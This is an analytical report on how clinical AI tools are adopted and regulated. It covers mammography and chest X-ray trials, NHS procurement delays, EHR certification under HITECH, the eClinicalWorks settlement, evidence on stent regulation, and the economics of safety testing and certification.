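Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnose between rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. They matter because a programme can find more cancers by detecting small ones that would never have caused harm. If AI catches dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between rounds. Chance could explain the fall that AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents as established. The trial used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old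 one by more than a small, preset margin. For a health service that wants to drop a second reader, showing that AI is not much worse matters more than proving it is better. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of the generally more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones.

In January 2025, a year before the final MASAI paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* described the use of AI in Germany's screening programme. It gives workload as a main reason for using AI. Two radiologists had to read each scan, there were too few radiologists, and guidelines had begun to recommend screening for younger and older women as well. The MASAI researchers say their findings could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where staff are scarce, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results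 in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

The shortage seems to motivate adoption, and the MASAI trial makes it easier to defend. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's expert panel said the trial's results confirmed a role for AI-supported reading in the future of screening. This is good evidence that the trial has influenced expert opinion, but its final results are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their effect on national programmes.

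A programme that wants to copy MASAI also has to decide how far the trial applies to the product it would buy today. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past scans from Norway's programme. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the old one to 87.1%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version looks at least as good, but several AI systems tested on Norwegian scans have reached nearly the same AUC, about 0.92 to 0.93, which suggests that accuracy may be levelling off. The researchers think the remaining challenge may be how best to combine AI with radiologists. MASAI tested one combination, and a programme that organises its reading differently can't assume it will get the same results.

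### Why approved tools were slow to reach NHS hospitals

In 2023, NHS England's AI Diagnostic Fund offered £21 million to help hospitals install AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, working in 12 regional networks. These hospitals had money set aside for the tools, so the programme shows what besides funding can hold up adoption.

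Clinical evidence did not prompt the programme. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, found too little evidence to recommend any AI product for reading chest X-rays. However, proof of safety was a condition for bidding. Suppliers had to meet the requirements of the medical device regulator, the MHRA, and comply with data protection law and a cybersecurity standard.

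Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents from ten of the networks. Each network received four to nine bids. Every bidder had met the entry condition, so the condition could not help panels choose between them. Panels scored the bids on clinical effectiveness, cost and other criteria, and most of the winning tools had the highest score for quality. Of the 16 suppliers that bid, only two won contracts. But some panel members doubted their ability to tell the bids apart, and some found the documents too long and too technical. They thought a demonstration on the hospital's computer systems would help.

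NHS England expected hospitals to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using AI in December. In the three networks the researchers followed most closely, hospitals signed in March, May and September 2024. Only 24 of the 66 trusts were using AI by November 2024, and 43 by June 2025, so about a third had not started 18 months after the planned date.

Ramsay and colleagues organised their findings with NASSS, a framework from implementation science, which studies why useful practices and technologies do or do not become part of routine care. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) introduced the framework to predict and evaluate the success of health technologies. The name refers to five ways a technology can fall short: nonadoption, abandonment, and failure to scale up locally, spread to other places or be sustained over time. The framework covers seven domains.

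| Domain | What it covers | What happened in the NHS programme |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The illness that the technology addresses | Doctors often diagnose lung cancer late, and an X-ray is only the first of several tests |
| Technology | How it works and what users need to know | Trusts had different imaging systems, so suppliers often had to connect the AI separately at each one |
| Value proposition | Who benefits and by how much | Trusts hoped for shorter waits, but seven networks struggled to supply data on the benefits |
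| Adopters | Staff, patients and carers | Some senior clinicians asked who would be accountable for a missed diagnosis, and training did not settle the question |
| Organisation | Capacity to change and the work involved | Trusts without a project manager left the work to busy clinical staff or to a network team with little time |
| Wider system | Policy, regulation and law | Networks chose the tools but had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, and losing suppliers raised legal challenges |
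| Adaptation over time | Whether the technology lasts | One supplier went bankrupt and its customer had to stop using the tool |

*Contextual Factors That Impact the Implementation of Patient Portals* explains that each domain can be simple, complicated or complex. A simple domain has few parts and behaves predictably, a complicated one has many parts but is still largely predictable, and a complex one has many parts that affect one another unpredictably. Connecting an AI tool to one hospital's imaging system is complicated, because it takes many steps but a good team can plan them. Connecting it across a network is closer to complex when each trust waits for its own approvals and releases staff as it can.

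The MHRA's safety requirements applied to the whole country, but each trust also had its own committees and forms for patient safety and data protection. Many trusts were unwilling or unable to process another organisation's paperwork, and some committees rarely met. One trust saved time by having its safety officer join a long project meeting and approve the risk documents there. Six networks said it was important to have a clinical champion, a respected clinician who understood AI and could steer the project through local approval.

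Better safety evidence would have done little to solve most of these problems. It is relevant to the value proposition and may reassure adopters, but it would not have connected computer systems or given radiologists time for meetings. A single national safety assessment accepted by every trust might still have sped up adoption by sparing staff from repeating the work 66 times, even if it did not increase confidence in the tools.

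NASSS also casts doubt on the four-link chain from assurance to changed care. *The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time* (2025) describes healthcare as a system full of feedback, where simple cause-and-effect reasoning works poorly. TREWS supports this, because much of the evidence for it came from clinicians using it. But the framework does not measure how much each domain matters, so researchers can fit almost any success or failure into it afterwards. It gives a hospital a good list of things to check before buying, but no way for a government to estimate how much adoption would rise if the evidence improved.

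### A negative trial and a national roll-out

The trial NICE had been waiting for, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), reported its results in March 2026. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI alerted radiology staff to suspicious X-rays so they could report on those first. On the other days, staff saw the AI's marks on the images but received no alert.

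| Median time from X-ray | With AI prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Woznitza told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next", such as booking the CT scan and the clinic appointment. Under national guidance, patients with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, but only 477 scans in the trial happened that quickly. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

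Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals in this setting should not use AI to reorder the queue, because it adds cost and complexity without helping patients. Less than three months later, in June 2026, the UK government committed £20 million to put AI for chest X-rays in every English trust by 2029. Its announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, calls the technology "proven" and does not mention the trial. It cites early data that radiologists now take an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days before for the most complex cases. It also predicts that faster analysis will help more patients start treatment within 62 days of referral. The trial's results contradict that prediction, because patients got their reports sooner but did not start treatment any sooner.

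The trial does not rule out other benefits. Staff could see the AI's marks on every day of the trial, so the trial could not measure whether the AI helps them spot cancers, which is the "second pair of eyes" role that the government emphasises. In 53 of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the AI flagged the X-ray but the radiology report was normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the report found an abnormality. Some of them might be diagnosed much sooner if staff looked again at X-rays the AI had flagged. But staff would also have to review many false alarms, and no one has yet tested whether the gain is worth the extra work.

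The fund's own evaluators give the programme modest support. In the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), they said that staff and patients were generally positive and that the AI was cost-effective, but they called the gain in patients' health "negligible". Results varied between trusts, with follow-up tests rising at some and falling at others. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the AI's effects, and said this did not seem to have influenced which sites received funding.

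The government could follow the trial's evidence without cancelling the roll-out. Trusts could install the tool as a second reader and turn on the queue function only if they can also offer a rapid CT scan to the patients it flags.

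## Have certification and regulation sped up adoption or slowed it?

Certification was part of the move to electronic records, the fastest technology adoption American hospitals have seen, but money probably drove most of it. The best evidence that testing requirements can raise use comes from heart stents. European doctors used a stent more as results came in from trials that American rules required. The same rules left American doctors with fewer stents to choose from and delayed their access to them. There is hardly any evidence that a certificate by itself persuades buyers, and the rules for AI are changing faster than anyone is measuring their effects.

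### Paying hospitals to buy certified records

In February 2009, Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH), which offered hospitals and doctors subsidies for using EHRs. To qualify, they had to use a system certified against federal criteria and show "meaningful use" of it by meeting a list of objectives. According to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, the first stage had 15 core objectives for clinicians, and from 2015 the government cut Medicare and Medicaid payments to clinicians who did not take part.

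The HITECH Act's subsidies for adopting electronic health records (EHRs) mostly covered general acute care hospitals and left out others, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used this difference in a 2017 study that compared how fast EHR adoption grew in 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals before and after the payments began. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* describes the study, and the figures come from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

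| | Yearly rise in adoption before the payments (2008–10) | Yearly rise after (to 2015) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Adoption sped up in both groups, so something besides the subsidies also contributed, such as better software or pressure to exchange records with other hospitals. If the eligible hospitals would have sped up by the same 3.2 points without the law, the law added the remaining 7.8 points a year, or about 39 points over five years. Adler-Milstein concluded that "incentives work".

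The study can't completely separate the effect of certification from that of the payments, because eligible hospitals got both at once. Ineligible hospitals could buy the same certified systems, so if certification alone reassured buyers, their adoption should have sped up too. It did, by 3.2 points a year, but that figure also includes the effect of everything else that changed. A reasonable guess is that certification alone had a small effect and the payments a large one. That could be wrong if the federal criteria suited general hospitals much better than psychiatric ones, because a certificate for the wrong kind of system wouldn't reassure buyers.

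Acute care hospitals also received about $21 billion in payments, or nearly $5 million for each eligible hospital in the study. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* reports that 98% of US hospitals took part. No government has offered payments like these for clinical AI.

Certification still served a purpose under HITECH, though a different one from building trust. The government was paying hospitals to install software and needed a way to decide which systems qualified, or it would have ended up paying for ones that couldn't do what the law intended. Hospitals wanted certified systems because only those brought in the subsidy.

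Of the four links from assurance to changed care, HITECH did a lot for the purchase but much less for the later links, including getting hospitals to use their new systems well. The law's critics described a "check the box" programme, in which hospitals tracked measures such as the number of secure messages they sent. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* cites research that HITECH failed to spread more advanced functions, including electronic ordering and decisions based on data. Certifiers tested products before hospitals installed them. The programme also required testing in real use, but according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, those later evaluations "were never effective".

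Small, rural, independent and for-profit hospitals were slower to adopt electronic health records in the early years, even though subsidies were available, according to *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*. Rural and independent hospitals are now behind in adopting AI too.

### A vendor that passed by typing in the answers

Tying federal money to certification gives companies a reason to cheat. In 2017, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest American EHR companies, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims that it had misled its certifier. No court found the company liable.

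To be certified, eClinicalWorks's software had to retrieve standard drug codes from a complete database, but the certification test used 16 codes. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company typed those 16 codes directly into its software, which let it pass without having the required function. The government also alleged that the software did not reliably record imaging orders or check for drug interactions, and that the company paid kickbacks to customers who promoted it.

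Doctors who bought the system had good reason to think it checked for drug interactions, because an accredited independent body had certified it. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City's health IT programme, started the case with a lawsuit and received about $30 million of the settlement. Exposing what the certifier had missed took a user with technical knowledge and a law that rewards whistleblowers.

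The remedy was closer to what one would want from certification. For five years eClinicalWorks had to pay an independent organisation to assess its quality controls and report twice a year. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and keep a full list of them on its customer portal. Customers could get updated software free or move their data to another supplier without penalty.

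AI certification could easily have the same weakness. If a certifier tests every sepsis model on the same patient records, developers will learn what the records contain, and some will tune their models to them, perhaps without meaning to cheat. A certifier can reduce the problem by keeping the test data secret and changing it regularly, or by checking performance at hospitals that already use the product.

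### Stents in Europe and America

The government changed payment and certification for EHRs together, so coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open, give clearer evidence of the effect of testing requirements. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared stents in the US and five European countries from 2004 to 2013, using monthly prices and purchases from 372 American and 416 European hospitals.

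In both the United States and Europe, a maker had to show that its stent was safe. The FDA also required proof that it was effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial costing tens of millions of dollars. In Europe, a private notified body granted the CE mark, and smaller, cheaper trials were normally enough.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents with a published trial before launch | 86% | 20% |
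| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median total time in trials | 28 months | 19 months |
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Average number in use at one hospital | 5 | 8 |

Stent models sold in both Europe and the US reached the US an average of 10 months later, or 17 months later for the more advanced drug-coated stents. Of the models sold in Europe, 81% never reached the US. This is about as clear as evidence in medical technology gets that regulatory paperwork slows adoption. But the missing models mattered less than the 81% suggests, because they made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used.

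To test whether doctors valued the extra evidence, Grennan and Town compared stents within Europe, because American and European doctors differ in many ways. Some of the stents on sale there were going through American trials at the time, with results coming out regularly at conferences and in journals, while others were not. European doctors could already buy both kinds, so European approval can't explain any difference in how use of the two kinds changed.

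They measured each stent's use against the number of patients whose arteries doctors had examined but who got no stent. Over the first two years on the European market, this ratio rose about 2.7-fold for stents in American trials and about 1.6-fold for the others. Variation in use also shrank by more than half among the stents in trials but only slightly among the others, as one would expect if doctors were learning which stents were good. Before the trials reported, use of the two groups varied about equally, so doctors seem to have had as much to learn about one group as about the other.

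The gap between the two groups could be due to chance on either measure alone, so the argument depends more on several patterns taken together. When the trial-tested stents later launched in the US, after their results were known, their use there was flat from the start. The rise in Europe was therefore probably not just the normal slow spread of a new product. Grennan and Town also looked at the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries, which faced similar rules in Europe and the US. They found no delay between the two markets and no sign that doctors were learning about the balloons over time.

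A stent called CoStar, which European regulators had allowed on to the market, had promising early results in small groups of patients. Johnson & Johnson bought the technology before the main American trial, which then showed doctors that CoStar was less effective than existing stents. CoStar lost most of its European customers. This is the clearest example so far of evidence about safety or effectiveness changing what hospitals buy, but the evidence reduced adoption, which would look like failure if we counted only adoption.

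In a small check, Grennan and Town looked for a jump in European use of a stent when it finished its American trial or won FDA approval, and found none. Use rose gradually as the data arrived. European cardiologists seem to have responded to the evidence behind the approval and paid little attention to the approval itself. But they are a small group of specialists who follow trials closely, and a family doctor choosing an AI tool may have no better guide than regulatory approval.

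### How long a trial is worth waiting for

A longer trial gives doctors better information but makes patients wait longer, so at some point more testing does more harm than good.

Suppose companies develop ten devices, each for a different condition that affects 1,000 patients a year. Each device has four years before something better replaces it. Six of the devices help three more patients in every 100 than the existing treatment does, and the other four help two fewer, but nobody knows which are which.

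If the regulator requires no trial, doctors are wary and give each device to half of the suitable patients. Over four years, 20,000 patients get a new device. On average it helps one extra patient in 100 (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2), so 200 more patients benefit.

Now suppose the regulator requires a one-year trial. The makers of one good device and one bad device can't afford it and give up. The trials expose the three remaining bad devices. Doctors, now confident, give the five good ones to every suitable patient for the three years that are left. That is 15,000 patients, of whom 450 benefit. If one year is enough to sort good from bad, any longer trial only adds delay:

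| Length of required trial | Devices on the market | Patients who get a new device | Extra patients helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20,000 | 200 |
| One year | 5 | 15,000 | 450 |
| Two years | 5 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Three years | 5 | 5,000 | 150 |

Both views from the start of this report apply here, because the trial doubles the use of each good device by earning doctors' trust but halves the number of devices on the market. A one-year trial is clearly better than none, but a three-year trial is worse. The result also depends on how wary doctors were of untested devices. If they had given every untested device to every suitable patient, 400 extra patients would have benefited without a trial, and the one-year trial would have been only slightly better.

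Grennan and Town did this calculation with real data, estimating how much doctors valued a stent, how much uncertainty put them off, and how quickly trials reduced it. They then found the trial length that would give the greatest total surplus, meaning the value to patients and buyers plus the makers' profits, minus the cost of trials. The best length was 16 to 17 months beyond what Europe required, which would have raised total surplus by about 4% to 6%. The difference between American policy and the best policy was too small to detect in the data. Europe was also getting free information from American trials, and allowing for that cut the estimated gain from stricter European rules by more than half.

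They warn against applying the 16 months to other products, and their own variations show why. The best length depends on:

- How much new products differ in quality. If stents had varied half as much, the best extra trial would have lasted five months at most and gained almost nothing. If they had varied twice as much, it would have lasted 18 or 19 months and gained 10% to 14%.
- How much each month of a trial teaches. At a fifth of the estimated rate, extra testing was hardly worth doing.
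- What trials cost. Grennan and Town assumed $1.6 million a month. At five times that price, if many makers dropped out, extra trials added no total surplus.

Clinical AI tools seem to vary a lot in quality, and the first version of Epic's sepsis model did so even between the hospitals using it. This variation argues for more testing. But each month of a software trial provides less useful information if the developer replaces the version that was tested, and the Transpara software in the MASAI breast screening trial had a newer version by the time the final results came out. Nobody has estimated the best trial length for any AI tool.

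Grennan and Town could measure only the value of extra proof that a stent worked, because both regions required similar evidence that it was safe. They also left out products that the rules deterred companies from starting to develop.

They also found almost no sign that European doctors learned about a stent's quality from using it, probably because nobody systematically linked the stent a patient received to what happened afterwards. If monitoring after launch yielded as much information as a trial, at no extra cost, regulators could let products in after the basic European tests and total surplus would rise by 15% to 18%. This is the best quantitative argument for the approach that Britain's commission on AI favours. But it depends on hospitals collecting the data, and evaluators found many NHS trusts poorly equipped to do that for their chest X-ray AI.

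### Europe tightens its device rules

The EU moved closer to the American approach in May 2021, when its Medical Device Regulation took effect and began requiring device makers to provide more clinical evidence. In a London School of Economics post, Grennan and Town called the new requirements "a step in the right direction" for products like stents.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has been hard to comply with. Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale, and there were too few notified bodies, the organisations that issue them, to do so on time. In 2023, EU lawmakers gave makers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, because they feared that hospitals would run short of devices. In its own review, the European Commission described the costs and delays as often disproportionate.

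That is a meaningful admission from the body that proposed the rules, but it is weaker evidence of how many devices hospitals lost. Manufacturers have said in industry surveys that they planned to withdraw products, but companies that want looser rules have a reason to stress such plans. Some of the devices may also have been old ones that few doctors used. In the stent data, the least-used products accounted for most of the difference in choice between Europe and the US. A good test would count the devices that hospitals stopped buying and check whether each one had an adequate substitute.

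Some of the delay also had little to do with the standard of evidence. Patients wait while a device is queued at a notified body, just as they would during a longer trial, but doctors learn nothing from the wait. Europe could shorten the queue without lowering the evidence requirements.

### The rules for clinical AI

Several schemes now apply to clinical AI, or soon will.

| Scheme | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
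|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Explains which software escapes device rules | Revised in January 2026 |
| US transparency rule for AI in health records | Makes EHR developers publish 31 facts about each predictive tool | In force since January 2025, ends on 28 December 2026 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Advises hospitals on using AI responsibly | Published in September 2025, with a voluntary certification planned to follow |
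| NHS clinical safety standards (DCB0129 and DCB0160) | Require makers and NHS organisations to assess and document a system's risks to patients | Mandatory in England |
| EU AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Add requirements on data, documentation and human oversight | Postponed to August 2028 for AI in medical devices |

There is not yet good data on whether any of the five raised or lowered adoption. Each applies to everyone it covers at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group like the hospitals that HITECH left out.

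#### Which decision support escapes the FDA

Congress decided in 2016 that decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions with recommendations. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation and not rely mainly on the software.

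Whether a company needs clearance depends on how the FDA interprets those criteria. Under its 2022 guidance, software generally counted as a device if it supported time-critical decisions or gave a single recommendation when it could have listed several options. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, said this approach went beyond the law and held back new products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

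The FDA relaxed several of its positions in guidance issued on 6 January 2026. It will not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate", if the software meets the other criteria. Software for time-critical use no longer fails the criterion about recommendations for that reason, although it could still fail another one. The National Law Review noted that the agency had defended some of its old positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reported that the FDA withdrew a separate document on the clinical evaluation of software devices a day after the new guidance.

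The boundary between software that needs FDA clearance and software that is exempt is only partly clear. A clearer one should help both companies and hospitals, since a company that doesn't know whether it needs clearance may not build the product. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so a company with a single-recommendation tool still has to guess how the agency would judge it. A hospital that buys an exempt tool has no clearance to rely on and has to check the tool for itself, which poorer hospitals are the least likely to do.

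The criterion about reviewing the basis for a recommendation also relies on doctors checking the software's reasoning when they can. Experiments on automation bias provide little evidence that they will, especially when checking takes effort.

Researchers could measure the effect of this change by using software that analyses medical images, which still counts as a device, as a rough comparison group. If the old guidance held back products, the number of single-recommendation tools on sale and the number of hospitals using them should both grow faster from 2026 onwards than the same figures for image-analysis tools. The comparison would need to account for the rapid improvement of language models, which helps tools that read records more than tools that read scans.

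#### A label that few clinicians opened

ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required developers of certified EHRs to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they offered, starting in January 2025. These included who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how it performed, and who would maintain it. People often call such a summary a model card. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that HHS expected the information to let clinicians judge a tool's fairness, validity and safety. More than 96% of hospitals used certified systems, so the rule reached nearly all of them.

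ONC changed its mind within two years. In December 2025 it proposed to drop the model card and delete 34 of the 60 criteria for certified health software. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. It removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the rule ends both the requirement to provide the 31 facts and developers' duty to manage the risks of these AI tools.

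ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the cost of producing them discouraged investment. It also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Most commenters on the proposal disagreed, and some said ONC was counting the wrong readers, because the cards were mainly for the committees that choose and oversee a hospital's AI. If a committee reads a card once before a tool goes live on 10,000 patients, the reading rate will look close to zero even though the card served its purpose. ONC's evidence shows that the cards did little at the bedside, but apparently nobody checked whether they affected what hospitals bought.

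The available estimates of savings from deregulation cover much more than AI. HHS puts the savings from the whole final rule at $1.55 billion. For the broader proposal, ONC estimated in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) that developers would save 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, or 4,000 hours each. That is about the work of two full-time employees, which would barely matter to a company like Epic but would certainly matter to a start-up with ten staff. ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that lower costs will bring in new competitors and give hospitals more choice. This forecast is plausible, and more competition would be welcome in a market that Epic dominates.

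There is little sign that the transparency rule slowed hospitals' adoption of AI. Their use of generative AI grew quickly in 2025, the rule's first year in force. The rule mainly targeted predictive tools, not scribes, so this growth doesn't show that it helped, either.

From 28 December, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it in its contract. A large health system can insist on that, but a small rural hospital with one supplier and no AI committee has much less bargaining power. The change will therefore probably widen the gap in what hospitals know about their tools.

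#### Voluntary certificates and postponed duties

Private schemes may take over some of the oversight. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary joint guidance in September 2025. It covers topics including governance, local testing, monitoring and reporting of safety problems.

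A hospital would earn a certificate based on that guidance for how it manages AI, so the certificate would not show whether a particular product works. Its appeal to hospitals will depend on the benefits attached to it. Joint Commission accreditation matters to hospitals largely because Medicare accepts it as proof that they meet its conditions for payment. A voluntary AI certificate with no payment attached would leave hospitals in a similar position to those ineligible for HITECH incentives, which could buy certified systems but received no extra money for doing so.

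England has two compulsory safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to the maker of a system and DCB0160 to the NHS organisation that installs it. Each must identify how the system could harm patients and document what it has done about those risks, with a qualified clinician responsible. In principle, this gives every trust a reason to look at its own circumstances, which a national approval can't do. But in the chest X-ray programme, trusts repeated one another's safety paperwork. A standard that let trusts share the parts that don't vary between hospitals would avoid some of this repetition and keep most of the benefit.

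The EU's approach is still untested. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but lawmakers have delayed them by a year. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it also means another year in which they know rules are coming and can't yet show hospitals that they comply. If the trust view is right, some European hospitals will wait for compliant products. If the paperwork view is right, companies will try to sell as many tools as they can before the duties begin. Comparing monthly sales in the EU and Britain during 2027 and 2028 would help show which happens.

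## Who gains when a clinical AI tool is shown to be safe?

Where the rules on clinical AI are voluntary, loose or postponed, testing happens only if someone thinks it is worth paying for. Patients gain the most from testing, but hospitals and developers pay for it and get only part of the benefit. They have more reason to pay when buyers can tell safe tools from unsafe ones, when contracts or courts make someone pay for the harm, or when an accident makes the news. Malpractice law mainly puts pressure on doctors, who can't fix the software.

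### A rule for buyers

A hospital that treated clinical AI purely as an investment would adopt a tool when

*T* + *R* > *P* + *I* + *s* × *H*.

All the amounts are for one year:

- *T* is the value of the staff time the tool saves.
- *R* is extra payment, from a billing code or from seeing more patients.
- *P* is the price.
- *I* is the cost of integration, such as connecting the tool to the record system and training staff, spread over the years of use.
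- *H* is the expected harm, meaning the cost to everyone of the injuries the hospital expects the tool to cause, minus the cost of those it expects the tool to prevent.
- *s* is the share of that cost that falls on the hospital, through legal settlements, insurance premiums, extra treatment it can't bill for and lost patients.

Hospitals bear only part of the harm from an unsafe AI tool. Patients, their families and their insurers bear much of the rest, which weakens a hospital's incentive to test. For example, if local testing costs a hospital $50,000 a year and prevents $200,000 of harm, it is worth doing because it leaves everyone together $150,000 better off. But a hospital that bears 10% of the harm saves only $20,000, so it loses $30,000 by testing. It would have to bear 25% of the harm to break even.

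These figures are invented, and hospitals do care about patients beyond what the law makes them pay. A hospital would find the testing worthwhile if it counted each dollar of other people's losses as only 17 cents of its own. But it would still have to find the $50,000, and the hospitals with the thinnest margins test least.

Hospitals could also share the cost. If ten hospitals with similar patients split one test, each would pay $5,000 and save $20,000. But each would do better if the other nine paid and published the results, so they may never run the test. Sharing works only for the part of a test that applies across hospitals.

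### Which buyers can proof of safety tip?

Evidence that a tool is safe lowers a buyer's estimate of *H*, but the buyer's own expected cost falls only by its share of that reduction. If a trial lowers hospitals' estimates of expected harm from $400,000 to $200,000 a year and each hospital bears 10% of it, each hospital's own expected cost falls from $40,000 to $20,000. Price and integration cost each hospital $180,000 a year, but three hospitals would gain different amounts from using the tool.

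| Hospital | Time saved plus extra payment | Net gain before the trial | Net gain after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy | $300,000 | +$80,000 | +$100,000 |
| Fairly busy | $210,000 | −$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Quiet | $120,000 | −$100,000 | −$80,000 |

The trial changes only the fairly busy hospital's decision. The very busy one would have bought the tool anyway, and the quiet one needs a lower price more than better evidence. If hospitals' net gains were spread evenly between −$100,000 and +$100,000, the trial would change the decision at one hospital in ten.

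Proof of safety affects adoption more when buyers initially expect serious harm. If hospitals had expected $4 million of harm a year, their share would have been $400,000. None of the three would have bought the tool before the trial, and the same trial result would have persuaded two of them to buy it. So evidence should increase adoption more for an AI agent that changes prescriptions than for software that drafts notes. It also matters more where a hospital's board refuses to consider any tool without a certain kind of evidence.

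### Why buyers may not pay for safety they can't see

A hospital that wants a safer tool may still not pay extra for one, because it can't tell which tool is safer. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof explained how a market can collapse when only the sellers know the quality of their goods. In his model, owners value their used cars at anywhere from 0 to 2, spread evenly, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all the cars have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 0.5 to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, so nobody will pay 1 for them. The same thing happens at any other price, so no cars sell.

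A milder version of this could discourage developers from testing clinical AI. Suppose a hospital would pay $100,000 a year for a sepsis model it knew to be well tested and $60,000 for an untested one. Suppose also that testing adds $30,000 to the developer's yearly costs. Both sides would gain from testing. But if the hospital can't tell the two models apart, it pays the same for both, and the developer that skipped testing keeps an extra $30,000. Developers stop testing, hospitals come to expect that, and the price falls to $60,000.

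The lack of information about quality is in one way worse for clinical AI than for used cars. In Akerlof's market, owners learn about their cars by driving them, while a developer has to pay to find out how its software works in other people's hospitals. If testing isn't profitable, even the developer may not know the quality. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that almost no cleared AI device has a trial that measured patient outcomes, so it is probably common for neither the buyer nor the seller to know how good a device is.

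The problem is smaller for some tools. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) distinguishes experience goods, which buyers can judge after using them, from credence goods, which are hard to judge even after use. An AI scribe is mostly an experience good, because clinicians can check its drafts themselves. A sepsis alert is closer to a credence good, because when a patient recovers after an early alert, nobody knows what would have happened without it.

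In theory, sellers should publish their test results voluntarily. The developer with the best results has a reason to publish them, the next best then has to publish or look worse than it is, and so on until only the worst doesn't publish. Economists call this unravelling, and Dranove and Jin report that it often doesn't happen in practice. It seems not to happen in clinical AI either, since many of the FDA's public summaries omit basic facts about how the maker tested the device. A developer may not publish results because testing costs money or because it expects few buyers to read them.

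### Who pays the certifier?

An outside certifier can measure quality once for thousands of buyers, which is much cheaper than testing by each buyer. Dranove and Jin note that in voluntary schemes the seller often pays the fee. Underwriters Laboratories grew out of such an arrangement, in which an insurers' bureau tested electrical fittings for a fee from 1894. Good manufacturers used the results to set themselves apart from poor ones.

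When sellers pay for certification, a certifier that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Many people blamed bond rating agencies for giving good ratings to risky firms before the financial crisis of 2008. The need to protect its reputation limits how lenient a certifier can be, since a certificate that every applicant gets is soon worth little. But buyers may take years to notice lax standards, especially when a product's faults are hard to see.

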